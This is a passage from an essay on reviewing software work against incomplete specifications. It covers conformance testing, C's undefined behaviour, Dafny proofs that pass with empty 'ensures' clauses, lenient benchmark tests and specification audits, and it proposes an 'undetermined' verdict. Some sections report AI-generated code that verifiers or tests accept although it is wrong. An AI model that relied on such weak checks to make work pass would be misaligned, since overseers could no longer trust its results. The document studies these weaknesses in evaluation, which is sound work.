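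However, a gap can leave the implementer less freedom than it appears to. Janssen and Tretmans construct a specification that requires output x after a certain input but does not describe what follows if the tester first waits, sees no output and then gives the same input. Only x is allowed in the second case too, because waiting in silence doesn't change the system's state, so whatever the system does after the wait it could also do without one. A lenient reviewer therefore has to check whether the rest of the specification implies an answer for the missing case before deciding that the implementer was free.

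Leaving behavior open in one component's specification can also cause problems in the whole system. *Compositional Specifications for ioco Testing* (2019) shows that two components can each conform to their own specifications while the combination does not conform to the combined specification. One repair, called demonic completion, adds, for every unexpected input, a transition to a state in which everything is allowed. Conforming components then combine into a conforming system, but the completed specification can allow too much. In the paper's drinks machine, it allows the machine to acknowledge an order without serving a drink. Similarly, if several agents each write one part of a system, a lenient reviewer can pass every part of a product that doesn't work.

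*Compositionality, Decompositionality and Refinement in Input/Output Conformance Testing* (2016) extends ioco so that a specification can separate critical from non-critical unspecified inputs, and required outputs from merely allowed ones. A tester can then check whether the system visibly refuses an input. However, someone has to add these distinctions to the specification, because they can't be inferred from a missing transition alone.

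### Unspecified and undefined behaviour in C

The standard for the C programming language has several terms for behaviour it leaves open. Behaviour is "unspecified" where the standard offers two or more possibilities and doesn't require any one of them. The standard's example, reproduced at Shape of Code, is the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments. Behaviour is "implementation-defined" if the compiler's makers must choose a dependable behaviour and document it. Behaviour is "undefined" where the standard imposes no requirements, such as when a program writes to the sixth element of a five-element array.

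Many of these gaps are deliberate. Svoboda, in *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, a draft for the C committee, rejects the common belief that undefined behaviour always comes from oversight or failure to agree. Requiring a particular response to an out-of-bounds write would force every program to check every array access, which would make programs slower and compilers more complicated. The committee left the response undefined to avoid this.

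All of this supports passing a compiler, but C programs are judged differently. A program that contains unspecified behaviour and is otherwise correct is still correct under the standard, but Svoboda treats a program that reaches undefined behaviour as erroneous unless the particular compiler has defined that behaviour. The error is then in the program rather than the compiler, much as Naish's inadmissible calls are errors in the caller rather than in the merge program.

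C also shows what can happen when an implementer has a strong incentive to use its freedom. Programmers sometimes guard against a number growing too large with the test "if x + 1 > x". For signed integers, exceeding the largest value is undefined, so a compiler may assume that it never happens. The test is then always true, and Svoboda reports that many compilers remove it to make the program faster, which the standard allows. The resulting bugs often don't appear at the lower optimisation settings that developers use while testing, and some have become security vulnerabilities. The C committee's charter now includes the goal of eliminating or reducing undefined behaviour.

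### Freedom or oversight

The C standard doesn't distinguish what its writers chose to leave open from what they forgot. Keaton (2018), in *Implicit Undefined Behavior in C*, reminded the committee that behaviour the standard never mentions has the same status as behaviour it explicitly calls undefined. The committee had made a stylistic choice not to list every such case, as it explained in response to a query submitted in 1990.

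An arithmetic example shows how little a reader can infer from such a gap. The 1999 edition defined the remainder of a division in terms of the quotient, but only when the quotient fits in the number type. Dividing the most negative integer by −1 gives a quotient one too large to fit, so the rule didn't cover the remainder, which is mathematically 0. Svoboda describes this as a case the paragraph neglected. When the committee revised the text in 2011, it made the behaviour explicitly undefined rather than requiring 0. Someone reading only the 1999 edition could not have known whether its writers wanted 0, wanted to leave compilers free, or had never considered the case.

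The C standard has a clause telling compiler writers how to treat cases it doesn't cover, conformance testers have their definition, and Naish's programmer has decided which inputs don't matter. A ticket usually comes with no such convention. The theories show that leniency is coherent once everyone has agreed that any behavior is acceptable where the specification says nothing, but they give no reason to think that whoever wrote a two-line ticket has agreed to that. In the study that "5-1" comes from, the full specification requires an error, but the ticket could have had the same wording if its writer hadn't cared what happened.

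Even formal specifications leave this doubt. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems. For each problem, a model must turn a prose description into a formal specification, write the program and prove it correct. For 13 problems, the description supported a different reading from the one in CLEVER's sound reference specification. The researchers had Claude classify the differences between such readings, and about half of the classifications (73 of 142) concerned the boundary of the input domain, where "5-1" also falls.

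### What a lenient check lets through

A program verifier is a lenient reviewer that lets every gap pass. It proves only that code satisfies a formal specification, so the code can be certified no matter what it does in cases the specification omits.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how much such a certificate can leave out. They used Dafny, a language in which programmers state what code must achieve in "ensures" clauses and a verifier checks the proof. They separated three questions: whether the verifier accepts the code, whether its ensures clauses refer to the accompanying specification, and whether that specification captures what the user asked for.

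To test the step from the first question to the second, they reproduced an earlier code-writing pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it ten times on each of HumanEval's 164 problems. The verifier accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 results, or 99.1%. Only 5.3% of the accepted results had an ensures clause, and 1.9% had one that used a definition from the specification. For the remaining 94.7%, the verifier had checked things like whether the program terminates, but not whether it returns the right answer. The clauses were missing partly because of the prompt, whose worked example had no ensures clause either. A clause can also state a meaningful condition without using a definition from the specification, so the absence of such a definition doesn't prove that a certificate is empty.

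The other experiment comes closer to a specification gap. Vempaty and colleagues built their own pipeline, which rejects any component whose ensures clauses don't refer to the specification. They then ran the fully verified programs against hidden tests.

| Problem set | Attempts | Fully verified | Verified but failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.5%) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode problems | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.8%) |

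They illustrate the failure with a program that should return the largest number in a list. The specification defines a condition called MaxCorrect, but it requires only that the result is not negative. The program returns 0 for [5, 3, 7], and the verifier accepts it.

Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 353 failures could come from errors in the tests or in translating the code to Rust. But passing the tests doesn't show that a specification was adequate either. They applied a stricter set of checks, including one that tests whether the specification rejects wrong outputs, to 1,316 VeriContest programs that had been verified and had passed the tests. Only 535 of them, about 41%, passed the stricter checks.

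CLEVER shows the same weakness in human-written specifications. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of its 161 reference specifications, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. Three AI systems had proved programs correct against the flawed references in 34, 33 and 24 cases, more often when the error made the specification weaker. An error that weakens a specification is easy to miss because the proof still succeeds and nobody has a reason to look again, whereas one that makes it demand too much tends to show up when the proof fails.

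Tests can be just as permissive when they are the only standard. One task in SWE-bench Pro, built from the forum software NodeBB, is to let users register with an invitation token and no email address. Both of its tests supply an email address, so code that still requires one can pass. This task was flagged in an independent audit of 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro problems. The audit found that lenient tests were the most common fault, that many tests barely checked the requested feature, and that no test enforced some of the detailed requirements in task descriptions. Its method was much the same as that of the *Terminal Bench 2 Audit*, which gives a language model the task description, files, tests and a reference solution and has it rate the tests' coverage from 1 to 5. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro also found low-coverage tests. These faults matter beyond leaderboards because the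 environments used to train agents closely resemble benchmarks, as Gabor points out in *Every Benchmark is Broken*.

The NodeBB description included the requirement about email addresses, and the request for the largest number in a list also stated what was required, but the tests or the formal specification left these requirements out. A lenient reviewer that read the original requests would have failed both programs. The evidence against leniency is therefore strongest where the reviewer's standard omits something the author wrote, and weaker where the author really left something open.

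SWE-bench Pro's tests are more prone to reject correct work than to accept wrong work. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* (2026), the company Datacurve took 30 random tasks, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge the results independently. The benchmark's tests accepted wrong work 8.5% of the time and rejected correct work 24% of the time. On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, the rates were 0.3% and 1.1% respectively, so tests can keep both errors low.

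METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) gives a larger estimate of what gets through. Maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed its tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. This is not a rate of missed defects, because maintainers can have standards that appear in no issue text. The agents dated from mid-2024 to mid or late 2025, and they had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would.

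### When the lenient rule is right

The case is clearest when the specification itself grants the freedom. If the ticket states that callers never supply a reversed range and that any result will do, a reviewer should pass all the versions, including the one that returns [0]. A strict reviewer would pass them too, because every admissible reading of the ticket allows them. An author can get the same effect with a general clause like C's, which leaves the implementer free wherever the specification omits something. The author then accepts in writing the risk of having forgotten something. A milder clause, modelled on C's implementation-defined behaviour, could let the agent choose as long as it documents the choice.

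Without such a clause, the case for leniency depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. By the earlier calculation, if a missed defect does a quarter as much harm as a false alarm, passing the work is better whenever the author is more than 20% likely to accept it. A script that draws one chart for its own author may well meet this condition, since the author will see at once if something is wrong, while another round of review takes time. But a reviewer that has only the specification can't tell a chart script from a payment system unless told, so whoever sets up the review has to decide in advance whether it should be lenient.

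Letting a gap pass also requires that the stakes stay low, which depends on how easily the author can reverse the choice later. Some behaviour in C is undefined today because different platforms made different choices and existing software came to rely on them. Svoboda notes that defining it now would break some of those platforms and programs. If the function returns an empty list for "5-1", the author can easily change that to an error while the function has one caller. Once the function has been in a published library for a year, the same change may break programs whose authors took the empty list for the intended behaviour.

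## The case for completing the specification before review

The range ticket's author could most easily decide how the function should handle "5-1" before anyone has written it. People who favor completing the specification first think that strict and lenient reviewers are arguing over a case that should never have reached them. If somebody finds the gaps and the author closes them before review, R has a single member, the strict and lenient policies agree, and the reviewer needs only the verdicts pass and fail.

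Completing the specification first has other advantages. The agent that writes the code gets the rule too, so it can build the right thing at the first attempt, whereas an undetermined verdict comes after the work is done and may lead to a rewrite. The rule also applies to every later submission, so if five agents attempt the range ticket, the author decides about reversed ranges once instead of ruling on up to five functions. In Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment, testers did much better with the full rules than without them, which also supports this approach. But these benefits depend on somebody noticing the gaps in time.

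### An audit of 6,688 specifications

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* describes a large attempt to find gaps in specifications. Its benchmark gives coding agents chains of 20 requests taken from the histories of open-source Python projects, and checks each result with tests written by the projects' developers. A language model wrote the specification for each request from those tests, with help from commit messages and issue texts. The agents never see the tests, so they would fail unfairly if a specification left out something the tests require. Three models therefore audited the specifications before the evaluation began.

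The three reviewers were GLM-5.2, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which belong to different model families. Each saw the specification, the hidden tests and the project's code as it stood before the request, but not the developers' solution. They had to judge whether the specification describes all the public behaviour a competent engineer would need to know to pass the tests, including exceptions and edge cases, without dictating the internals. They reviewed the requests in order and had to submit a verdict on each before opening the next.

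A specification passed only if all three reviewers accepted the same wording. Of the 6,688 specifications, 4,989 (74.6%) passed on the first vote. For the other 1,699, the reviewers listed 8,539 missing details, about five per specification. GPT-5.6 then rewrote most of the contested specifications, and all three reviewers voted again on each rewrite. They accepted 1,389 of the 1,459. Claude Fable 5 made a further attempt at the 101 hardest cases, and 70 passed. The researchers discarded the 62 specifications still in dispute.

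GPT-5.6 rejected about 22% of the specifications, roughly twice as many as either of the other two models, so unanimous approval depended mostly on GPT-5.6. The other two together added only about four percentage points, bringing the share rejected by at least one model to 25.4%. A team that relied on GLM-5.2 alone would have called 89% of the same specifications complete.

The reviewers also saw the hidden tests, which few teams could show to theirs. So did the models that wrote and rewrote the texts. The researchers disclose this access as a limitation because it means that the specifications and tests are not independent. A reviewer who has the tests can find a gap by comparing them with the ticket. If a test calls the range function with "5-1" and the ticket has no rule for that input, the omission is obvious, whereas a reviewer without the tests would have to think of "5-1" unaided.

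The tests also determined what counted as complete, because the model that wrote the specifications was told to ignore any behaviour that no test exercises. A specification could therefore get all three votes and still omit everything the tests don't check. We also don't know how often the three votes were right, because no human-labelled sample exists yet, though the researchers have prepared a human review of 80 requests. Agents passed about as often with the rewritten specifications as with the untouched ones. We would expect this if the rewrites had closed the gaps, but also if the gaps had rarely mattered.

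### A reviewer at every stage

Most projects have no hidden tests to compare a specification with. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) studied the logs of nine pieces of work they had done themselves with Claude Code, from a numerical solver to the revision of technical books. In their workflow, the agent writes a decision record, a specification, a plan and a task list, and the user must approve each document before the next stage begins. Before the user sees a document, a second agent with read-only tools checks it against a fixed list of defects for that stage and grades each finding as blocking, serious or an observation.

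In 111 surviving reports on 20 documents, the reviewer raised 508 findings, 75 of them blocking. When it first reviewed each document, it found at least one blocking defect in 15 of the 20, including all four specifications. Some common complaints about specifications describe gaps, such as a subjective acceptance criterion or an earlier decision that the text failed to cover. The most frequent complaint, a technical claim without proof, is a different kind of defect.

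Nobody compared the reviewer's 75 blocking findings with an independent judgement of the documents, so Abdo and Brom cannot tell how many were real defects or how many defects the reviewer missed. There is some reason to doubt the findings, because the reviewer's instructions describe "no defect found" as the answer to expect most of the time, but the reviewer gave that answer in only 5 of its 111 reports. Either the documents were much worse than the workflow's designers had expected, or a model given a list of possible defects tends to report some. Abdo and Brom can't determine from the logs which explanation is right, and they had no comparable work done without the reviewer to show whether its findings improved the result.

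### Asking the author

Once a gap is found, it still has to be filled. In the BOBA audit, the hidden tests supplied the missing answers, but in ordinary work an agent has to ask the author for them.

In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) measured how well agents ask for missing information. They took 750 programming problems and made three unclear versions of each. One omitted the goal, one omitted technical conditions such as the sort order, and one replaced a precise term with a vague one. A scripted user answered the agents' questions using the original text. GPT-4o solved 8.9% of the unclear problems when it had to guess and 89.0% once it had the missing information.

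The eleven agents in the study differed widely in how many missing conditions they clarified by asking questions. Over a whole conversation, CodeLlama-70B clarified 38.5% and GPT5-Coder 95.1%. These models date from 2025 or earlier. Their instructions encouraged them to ask, so the figures show whether an agent could find the right question, but not whether it would have asked one in ordinary use.

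GPT-4o did worst on problems that contained a vague word, solving 6.7% of them, compared with 9.8% of those without a goal and 10.4% of those without a condition. A checklist can reveal a missing rule, but a word like "organize" looks like an instruction, and a reader who settles on one meaning may not notice that it has others. Vague wording may well also be more common than missing rules, as it was in the protocol standards that Dang and colleagues studied.

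Larger jobs are harder to clarify. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each paying the freelancer at least $4,000. A simulated client knew the complete requirements but answered only what the agent asked. The agent decided when it had asked enough and then built the software without further contact. For two models, the researchers also tried three other arrangements. The table gives the share of tasks in which the software passed every acceptance test.

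| Model | No questions | Questions while coding | Questions before coding | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 26% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 13% | 39% | 71% |

The last column is the best evidence for completing the specification first. Agents also did better when they asked early. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that this is perhaps because an agent that asks while it codes confuses its old assumptions with the new answers. However, both models were among the weakest of the nine in the study, and stronger ones may cope better with late answers.

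Asking questions before coding closed only 62% of the gap between having no information and having the complete requirements for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. One reason is that agents stop asking too soon. When the agent ended the conversation, the client had fully disclosed an average of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on which of the nine models was used.

Asking more questions does not reliably help. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from the issues in SWE-bench Verified and let a model question a simulated user before a coding agent started work. The agent solved 22.4% of the tasks with no questions, 35.6% with questions from GPT-5, and 41.6% with the full issue. Only about 37% of GPT-5's questions were about the removed information. As the number of questions rose, the share that the user could answer fell and the agent's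 success rate levelled off. A small model that the researchers trained to ask useful questions did slightly better than GPT-5 while asking three questions per task instead of five. When they left out the part of the training that rewarded answerable questions, the success rate dropped to 24.4%, close to the rate with no questions.

The simulated users in these studies could consult a complete text, whereas a real author may never have thought about "5-1". Asking is still worthwhile because it makes the author decide, but the answer may be a guess that changes once they see the function working.

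### Gaps that appear only in the work

Reviewers cannot find every gap by reading. After its evaluation runs, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* dropped 14 chains in which a hidden test depended on how the developers had happened to implement an earlier request. A model that passed the test when building on the developers' code failed it when building on its own. All three reviewers had accepted the specification with the test in front of them, and the problem became visible only when the earlier request was implemented differently.

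More gaps may have survived the unanimous audit by reviewers who had seen the tests. A model sorted the 4,787 failed requests from the ten agents' first attempts by cause, and a second model re-ran the doubtful ones. They attributed 795 failures, about 17%, to a hidden test that was stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. These labels are rough, since two models given the same instructions in an earlier round chose the same label in only 55% of cases. The 795 failures are about 1.4% of all 56,000 attempts (5,600 by each of the ten agents), but the 17% matters more to anyone reading the fail verdicts. If the labels are right, about one fail in six was not clearly the agent's fault.

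People who commission software also think of requirements later. In the Upwork conversations behind *SWE-Clar*, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came up later. The timestamps don't show when the freelancers began to code. In Abdo and Brom's projects, the user approved every task list before work started. The agents running the work still added numbered amendments during it, although the workflow had no rule for them.

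One response is to review the specification again, but it is hard to know when to stop. Abdo and Brom counted 30 repeat reviews that followed a report with no blocking findings, and 6 of them raised new blocking findings, so one such report did not show that the document was finished. The reviewer may have missed these defects earlier, or edits made between the reviews may have introduced them. Their workflow asked for a single review per document, yet in the three projects with transcripts, repeat reviews used 75% of the reviewer's tokens. They also cite a case study by Abenhaim in which an agent refined one specification through 14 cycles before any implementation began.

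### When detail becomes the solution

Added detail can also reveal too much of the solution. Several benchmarks repair vague tasks with hints taken from the reference solution, and *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) examines how much those hints give away. On 68 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 10.3% from the task description alone. It solved 29.4% when it was also given the names, locations and signatures of the functions and other elements that connect the solution to the tests. It solved 72.1% when descriptions of behaviour, written by a model that had seen the reference solution, were added as well.

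The last figure is shaky. Each result comes from one run, and DeepSeek solved only 27.9% of these tasks in another comparison in the same paper, which used the same kinds of information in a different layout. In that comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna did worse with the behaviour descriptions (57.4%) than with names, locations and signatures alone (73.5%). A separate check gives firmer grounds for concern, because a model judge found no solution content in names and signatures but a good deal in the descriptions.

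The paper recommends adding only names, locations and signatures to the specification. This avoids giving away the solution but leaves some guesswork about behaviour. The judge rated the behaviour descriptions about as hard to work out without the reference solution as the interface details (1.50 and 1.56 respectively, on a scale from 0 to 3).

One task shows how hard it is to separate a requirement from part of the answer. It asks for a function that chooses a suitable language setting, or locale, in the automation tool Ansible. The short hint gives the function's name, file and signature. The full hint is thirteen times as long and adds the exception to raise, the locales to prefer and the shell command to run. A benchmark designer would see naming the exception as giving away part of the answer, but a reviewer needs that rule, which is of the same kind as "a reversed range raises an error",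 to judge a function that returns a default value instead.

The shell command, however, prescribes how to obtain the result, so a reviewer who holds the work to the text would have to fail a function that obtains the same locales in another way. Too much detail can therefore also cause false alarms. Outside benchmarks, it is fine for a specification to make the work easier, but an author who spells out every step has done much of the job they meant to delegate.

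### What is left for the reviewer

Completing the specification first still requires someone to judge whether the text leaves something open. In the BOBA audit, a vote of "insufficient" was that judgement, an undetermined verdict on the specification alone, given before there was any work to review.

Anyone who checks a specification before the work is done has to allow for everything an agent might produce. Suppose a ticket asks for a list of user names and leaves the order unclear. Somebody checking the ticket beforehand should ask the author about the order. A reviewer looking at finished code that sorts the names doesn't need to ask, because the code is correct whether or not the ticket requires sorting. Completing the specification first therefore means the author must answer some questions that would never have come up in the work, and a long specification can raise a great many. With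 an undetermined verdict, the author has to answer only where the work has run into a gap, but the answer comes later and may mean redoing the work.

This favours closing the gaps that are easy to foresee or where a mistake would be serious, and keeping "undetermined" as a third verdict for the rest. Without that verdict, a reviewer that finds a remaining gap must apply the strict or the lenient policy. A reviewer told that the specification is complete may also be less likely to notice the gap.

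Reviewers don't need a third verdict when somebody can list all the relevant questions beforehand. Small functions like those in Haeri and Ghelichi's core tasks come close to this, as do benchmarks with a fixed set of tests. Benchmark designers can also discard unclear specifications. When the three reviewers in the BOBA audit could not agree on 62 specifications, the researchers removed them, and lost another 560 requests because the chains could not have gaps. Most teams can't discard a customer's unclear request, so somebody has to find out what the customer wants.

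## How a reviewer reaches an undetermined verdict

Suppose the range ticket had no rule for reversed ranges, and a reviewer had to judge a function that returns an empty list for "5-1". A pass would wrongly imply that the ticket accepts the empty list, and a fail would wrongly imply that the ticket rules it out. Reviewers need the third verdict, "undetermined", because it is the only one the ticket supports in a case like this.

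The third verdict also distinguishes a defect in the ticket from a defect in the work. If five agents attempt the ticket and a strict reviewer fails all five, anyone reading the results will probably conclude that the agents are bad at ranges. Five undetermined verdicts that cite the same missing rule suggest instead that the ticket is at fault.

A less obvious advantage is that definite verdicts survive clarification. Say the author later adds text that removes some readings and leaves at least one, so that R shrinks to a smaller set R′. Work that satisfied every reading in R also satisfies every reading in R′, and work that violated every reading in R violates all that remain. Only the undetermined verdicts can change. Two-valued reviewers can't offer this, since the author's answer on "5-1" may overturn a strict fail or a lenient pass. (The guarantee doesn't cover an author who changes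 a rule, or who adds a requirement that none of the earlier readings contained.)

If a reviewer only has to print the word "undetermined", it may well use that verdict to avoid hard cases. The procedure below therefore requires the reviewer to support the verdict with material that somebody else can check.

### The inconclusive verdict in TTCN-3

Testers of telecommunications equipment had a third verdict long before language models reviewed code. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, maintains TTCN-3, a language for writing conformance tests. Under ETSI's *ES 201 873-1 V4.13.1* (2021), a verdict can be pass, fail, "inconc" (inconclusive), none or error. "None" is the value before a test has set any verdict, and only the test system can set "error", which it does when a test breaks down while running. Spec Explorer, a tool that generates tests from a formal model, also has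 an inconclusive result, according to Microsoft's *Test Results and Conformance*.

"Inconclusive" differs slightly from "undetermined". A shared routine in ETSI's *LibCommon_VerdictControl* sets the verdict to inconclusive after a timeout, to fail after an error and to pass otherwise. After a timeout the tester lacks evidence because no reply came, even though the standard may be clear about what the reply should be. Gaps in the standard rarely show up when the test runs, because whoever wrote the test program had to choose a reading. No one has made that choice for an agent that reviews work directly against prose, so the agent needs a verdict for text that leaves a requirement open as well as for missing evidence.

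### From the text to a verdict

The reviewer first splits the specification into requirements that the work can meet or break separately, leaving out background and explanation. The range ticket yields three: "a-b" expands to the inclusive list, "2-5" gives [2, 3, 4, 5], and "7" gives [7]. The agent that did the work should have no part in the splitting. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a verifier that got all 42 of its unit cases right but received the wrong subproblems from the language model it was checking.

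For each behaviour of the work, the reviewer then quotes the clause that governs it word for word, so that a text search can confirm that the clause exists. The reviewer has to go through the behaviours as well as the requirements, because a list of requirements omits anything the author forgot. For example, the function does something when it receives "5-1", but the closest wording in the specification, "the inclusive list [a, ..., b]", doesn't settle what happens when a is larger than b.

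A missing clause matters only if it could change the verdict. The ticket also has no clause about variable names, but the function wouldn't fail because of them under any sensible reading. So the reviewer looks for a second admissible reading that would reverse the verdict. It doesn't need all of R, only one reading under which the work passes and one under which it fails, such as the empty-list and countdown readings of "5-1".

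This search is the weakest part of the procedure, since failing to find a second reading doesn't prove that there is none. Yin points to the same limit in checking equations, where substituting a number shows whether it is a solution but not whether the solver found every solution. Running the search several times may help. Zhou, Towey and Chen (2026), in *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements*, found that their model extracted different rules from the same text on different runs, even at temperature zero, which should make its output most repeatable. They merged the results of up to three runs. A reviewer could treat such differences as a hint that the text has more than one reading, though a model's output can also vary when the text is clear.

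The reviewer then judges the work under each reading as if that reading were the whole rule. Some vague wording doesn't affect the verdict. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a requirement that generated passwords show no identifiable pattern. The requirement doesn't specify who would have to identify the pattern, or from how many passwords. But code that always puts a letter first and a digit second breaks the requirement under any reasonable reading, so the verdict is fail.

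If the readings lead to different verdicts, the reviewer states the missing decision as a question. For the range function, it would ask, "If a is larger than b, should the function raise an error, return an empty list or count down?" The reviewer adds that the submitted function is right only if the answer is an empty list. Writing the question also tests whether "undetermined" is the right verdict. If the reviewer can't write a question whose possible answers lead to different verdicts, something other than the specification is stopping it from deciding, such as missing evidence, a broken environment or its own doubt, and it should report that under another label.

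The finished record for this function is short.

| Behaviour | Governing text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "2-5" gives [2, 3, 4, 5] | The example for "2-5" | pass |
| "7" gives [7] | The example for "7" | pass |
| "5-1" gives [ ] | "the inclusive list [a, ..., b]", which leaves reversed ranges open | undetermined |

### Triage in TestSuiteBench

No published system follows exactly these steps, but several implement parts of them. In TestSuiteBench's triage prompt, for example, Egashira and colleagues gave a model five labels for a failed test: faulty program, underspecified text, contradictory text, broken environment and unknown cause.

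Besides following the quotation rule for "contradiction", the model must support every verdict, whatever the label, by copying the failing line of the test and the program's output from the record of that failure. If the copied text does not occur there, the pipeline rejects the verdict and the model must judge the failure again. The prompt also forbids carrying a verdict over from one failure to the next, since tests in the same file often fail for unrelated reasons. Before reporting a contradiction, the model must run the failing command on the reference program and confirm that the test describes what that program does.

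The model is still not a reviewer in the sense used here, because it can run the reference program. It has the right answer and only has to decide whether the text would have led a reader to it. "Contradiction" also has a different meaning in this setting, where it covers a sentence that conflicts with the reference program even if the specification is internally consistent. A reviewer with only the text would accept that sentence and judge the work by it. Such a reviewer can find only contradictions between two passages of the specification, so it should have to quote both.

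In the prompt for failing programs, the model may blame the specification only if the failure is clearly due to it, but may blame the program without quoting any sentence that the program broke. That default makes sense for people who know the correct behaviour and want to avoid repeatedly rewriting the specification. It would be risky for a reviewer without the reference program, because the reviewer could fail work for breaking a rule it had made up, as the tester that insisted on "1h 0m 0s" did.

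Egashira and colleagues use a stricter rule in a companion prompt for generated tests that wrongly reject the reference program. To blame the test, the model must quote the sentence in the specification that shows the test required too much. If no sentence covers the behaviour, the model should normally label the case as underspecification. This rule suits a specification-only reviewer much better. The reviewer may fail the work only if it can quote the clause that the work violates.

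Some indirect evidence suggests that the labels track real differences in the text. For 30 programs, the researchers replaced their detailed specifications with the developers' own documentation and had GPT-5.6 Sol write tests from it. The share of tests that wrongly rejected the reference program nearly doubled, from 13.3% to 24.6%, while the number of failures per test that the triage attributed to underspecification tripled. If the model had assigned that label at random, both figures should have risen by about the same factor. This doesn't show how many individual labels were right.

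### The rule miner and code auditor at NIO

Zhou and colleagues tried a different arrangement on WiFi security software at NIO, a Chinese carmaker where Zhou works. One agent, the rule miner, reads the requirements sentence by sentence and keeps only statements that impose an obligation and that code could be shown to violate. It puts anything ambiguous, self-contradictory or otherwise impossible to verify in a separate list of defects in the requirements. It leaves words such as "random", "strong" and "instantly" out of the rules unless the text gives some way to measure them. A second agent, the code auditor, then compares the source code with these rules without running the code. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.6.

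The miner reported 75 issues in 222 items. One was a password policy that required uppercase letters, lowercase letters, digits and special characters, but gave as an example a pattern that didn't meet those requirements. Nobody had noticed for more than a year. A reviewer limited to pass or fail would have had to follow either the rule or the example, probably without reporting the conflict.

The auditor produced eight findings labelled fail or unknown, in code that had already passed its tests. One was a high-priority bug, which the developers fixed. Zhou and colleagues saw no false positives among the findings they checked by hand, and estimate that the method can verify more than half of the requirements that previously needed testing.

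These results are encouraging but limited, and Zhou and colleagues call them preliminary. They did not measure how many rules the miner missed. There were only eight findings, and the count combines fails with unknowns, so it doesn't show how often the auditor declined to decide. They attribute a few disputed cases to missing records of which code implements which requirement. That may be right, but "no false positives" then describes only the findings people could agree on. The figure of 75 is also not a count of specification gaps in the sense used here, because the miner also sets aside wording that is merely hard to verify.

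Another case from the study shows why a reviewer has to judge the code under each reading as a separate step. A requirement said that the car's WiFi hotspot should switch off when the system was "not in use", without defining the phrase. The miner marked the rule as low-confidence, but the auditor reported a high-confidence mismatch because the code checked only some local signs of inactivity rather than whether the whole system was in use. The code is wrong if "the system" means the whole vehicle, but may well be right if it means the hotspot. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the finding reveals a defective requirement rather than a bug, so the auditor was wrong to be confident after carefully checking the code against only one reading.

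Setting defective requirements aside before looking at the code has the opposite weakness, because the auditor can't fail code for breaking a requirement it never sees. Suppose a requirement calls for a "strong" password and the code accepts "1234". A strict miner would leave the requirement out of the rule base because "strong" is vague, even though "1234" isn't strong under any reading. A reviewer can therefore use the miner's defect list to look for gaps, but still has to check the work against each requirement on it.

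### When the evidence is missing

The procedure so far assumes that the reviewer can see what the work does, which was often the harder part at the payments company Ant Group. *When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS?* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied tests that involve several devices at once, such as a payment terminal and a phone that a mechanical arm brings near it. In one test, the phone was supposed to open an application page, but the automated judge looked at a screenshot of the terminal. In one run it passed the phone's step although the phone was still on its home screen, and in another it failed the step although the phone showed a relevant page.

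The requirement was clear both times. The judge was mistaken about what had happened, so rewriting the requirement would not have helped. Liu and colleagues therefore split the verdict into two decisions: which observations may count as evidence for a claim, and whether those observations show what the claim asserts. Their system has six labels: pass, fail, blocked device, blocked environment, failure of the testing agent, and uncertainty about the evidence. If several ways of matching records to a claim are admissible and lead to different answers, the system must abstain. This is the same logic as for readings, applied to possible histories of what happened instead of possible meanings of the text.

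A controlled experiment also tested whether it helps to match records to payments before judging the claims. It used 2,304 artificial payment claims, and many records shared identifiers, so a reviewer could easily credit one payment with another's success. GPT-5.6 Sol received all the records and the full written rules, and had to do the matching and judging in one step.

| Who matched the records, and who judged | Wrong passes (of 1,532) | Correct passes recognised |
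|---|---|---|
| The model did both | 160 | 76.3% |
| A program matched them, the model judged | 5 | 99.1% |
| A program did both | 0 | 100% |

The perfect score means little, because the program and the answer key follow the same matching rule. But the drop from 160 to 5 is good evidence that the model had trouble with matching rather than judging. Nobody has run the equivalent test for clauses and behaviours, where no program can do the matching. Still, a reviewer will probably do better if it writes down the governing clause before judging than if it does both in one step.

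This study also had an unplanned specification gap. In a field trial with 80 claims from real devices, the system agreed with the human labels on 95% and wrongly passed three. Two of the three came from a single run, in which a receipt showed that an initialisation step had failed. The phone and the receiver later displayed screens that the system accepted, so it passed both claims, but the annotators labelled both as "device blocked". The labelling rules listed uninitialised devices as blocked but did not specify whether this overrides a claim that is only about what a screen shows. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both interpretations are possible.

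The annotators had the evidence for those two claims, and another screenshot would have changed nothing. They lacked a rule about which consideration takes precedence. None of the six labels covers a missing rule, so the results count both cases as errors by the system. The remaining wrong pass has a related cause. The human label conflicted with an earlier instruction that a failed screenshot does not undo a touch that a receipt has already proved.

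### Combining the verdicts

A reviewer that judges each requirement separately usually has to return one verdict on the whole work. The work fails if any requirement fails. If none fails but at least one is undetermined, the work is undetermined. It passes only if every requirement passes.

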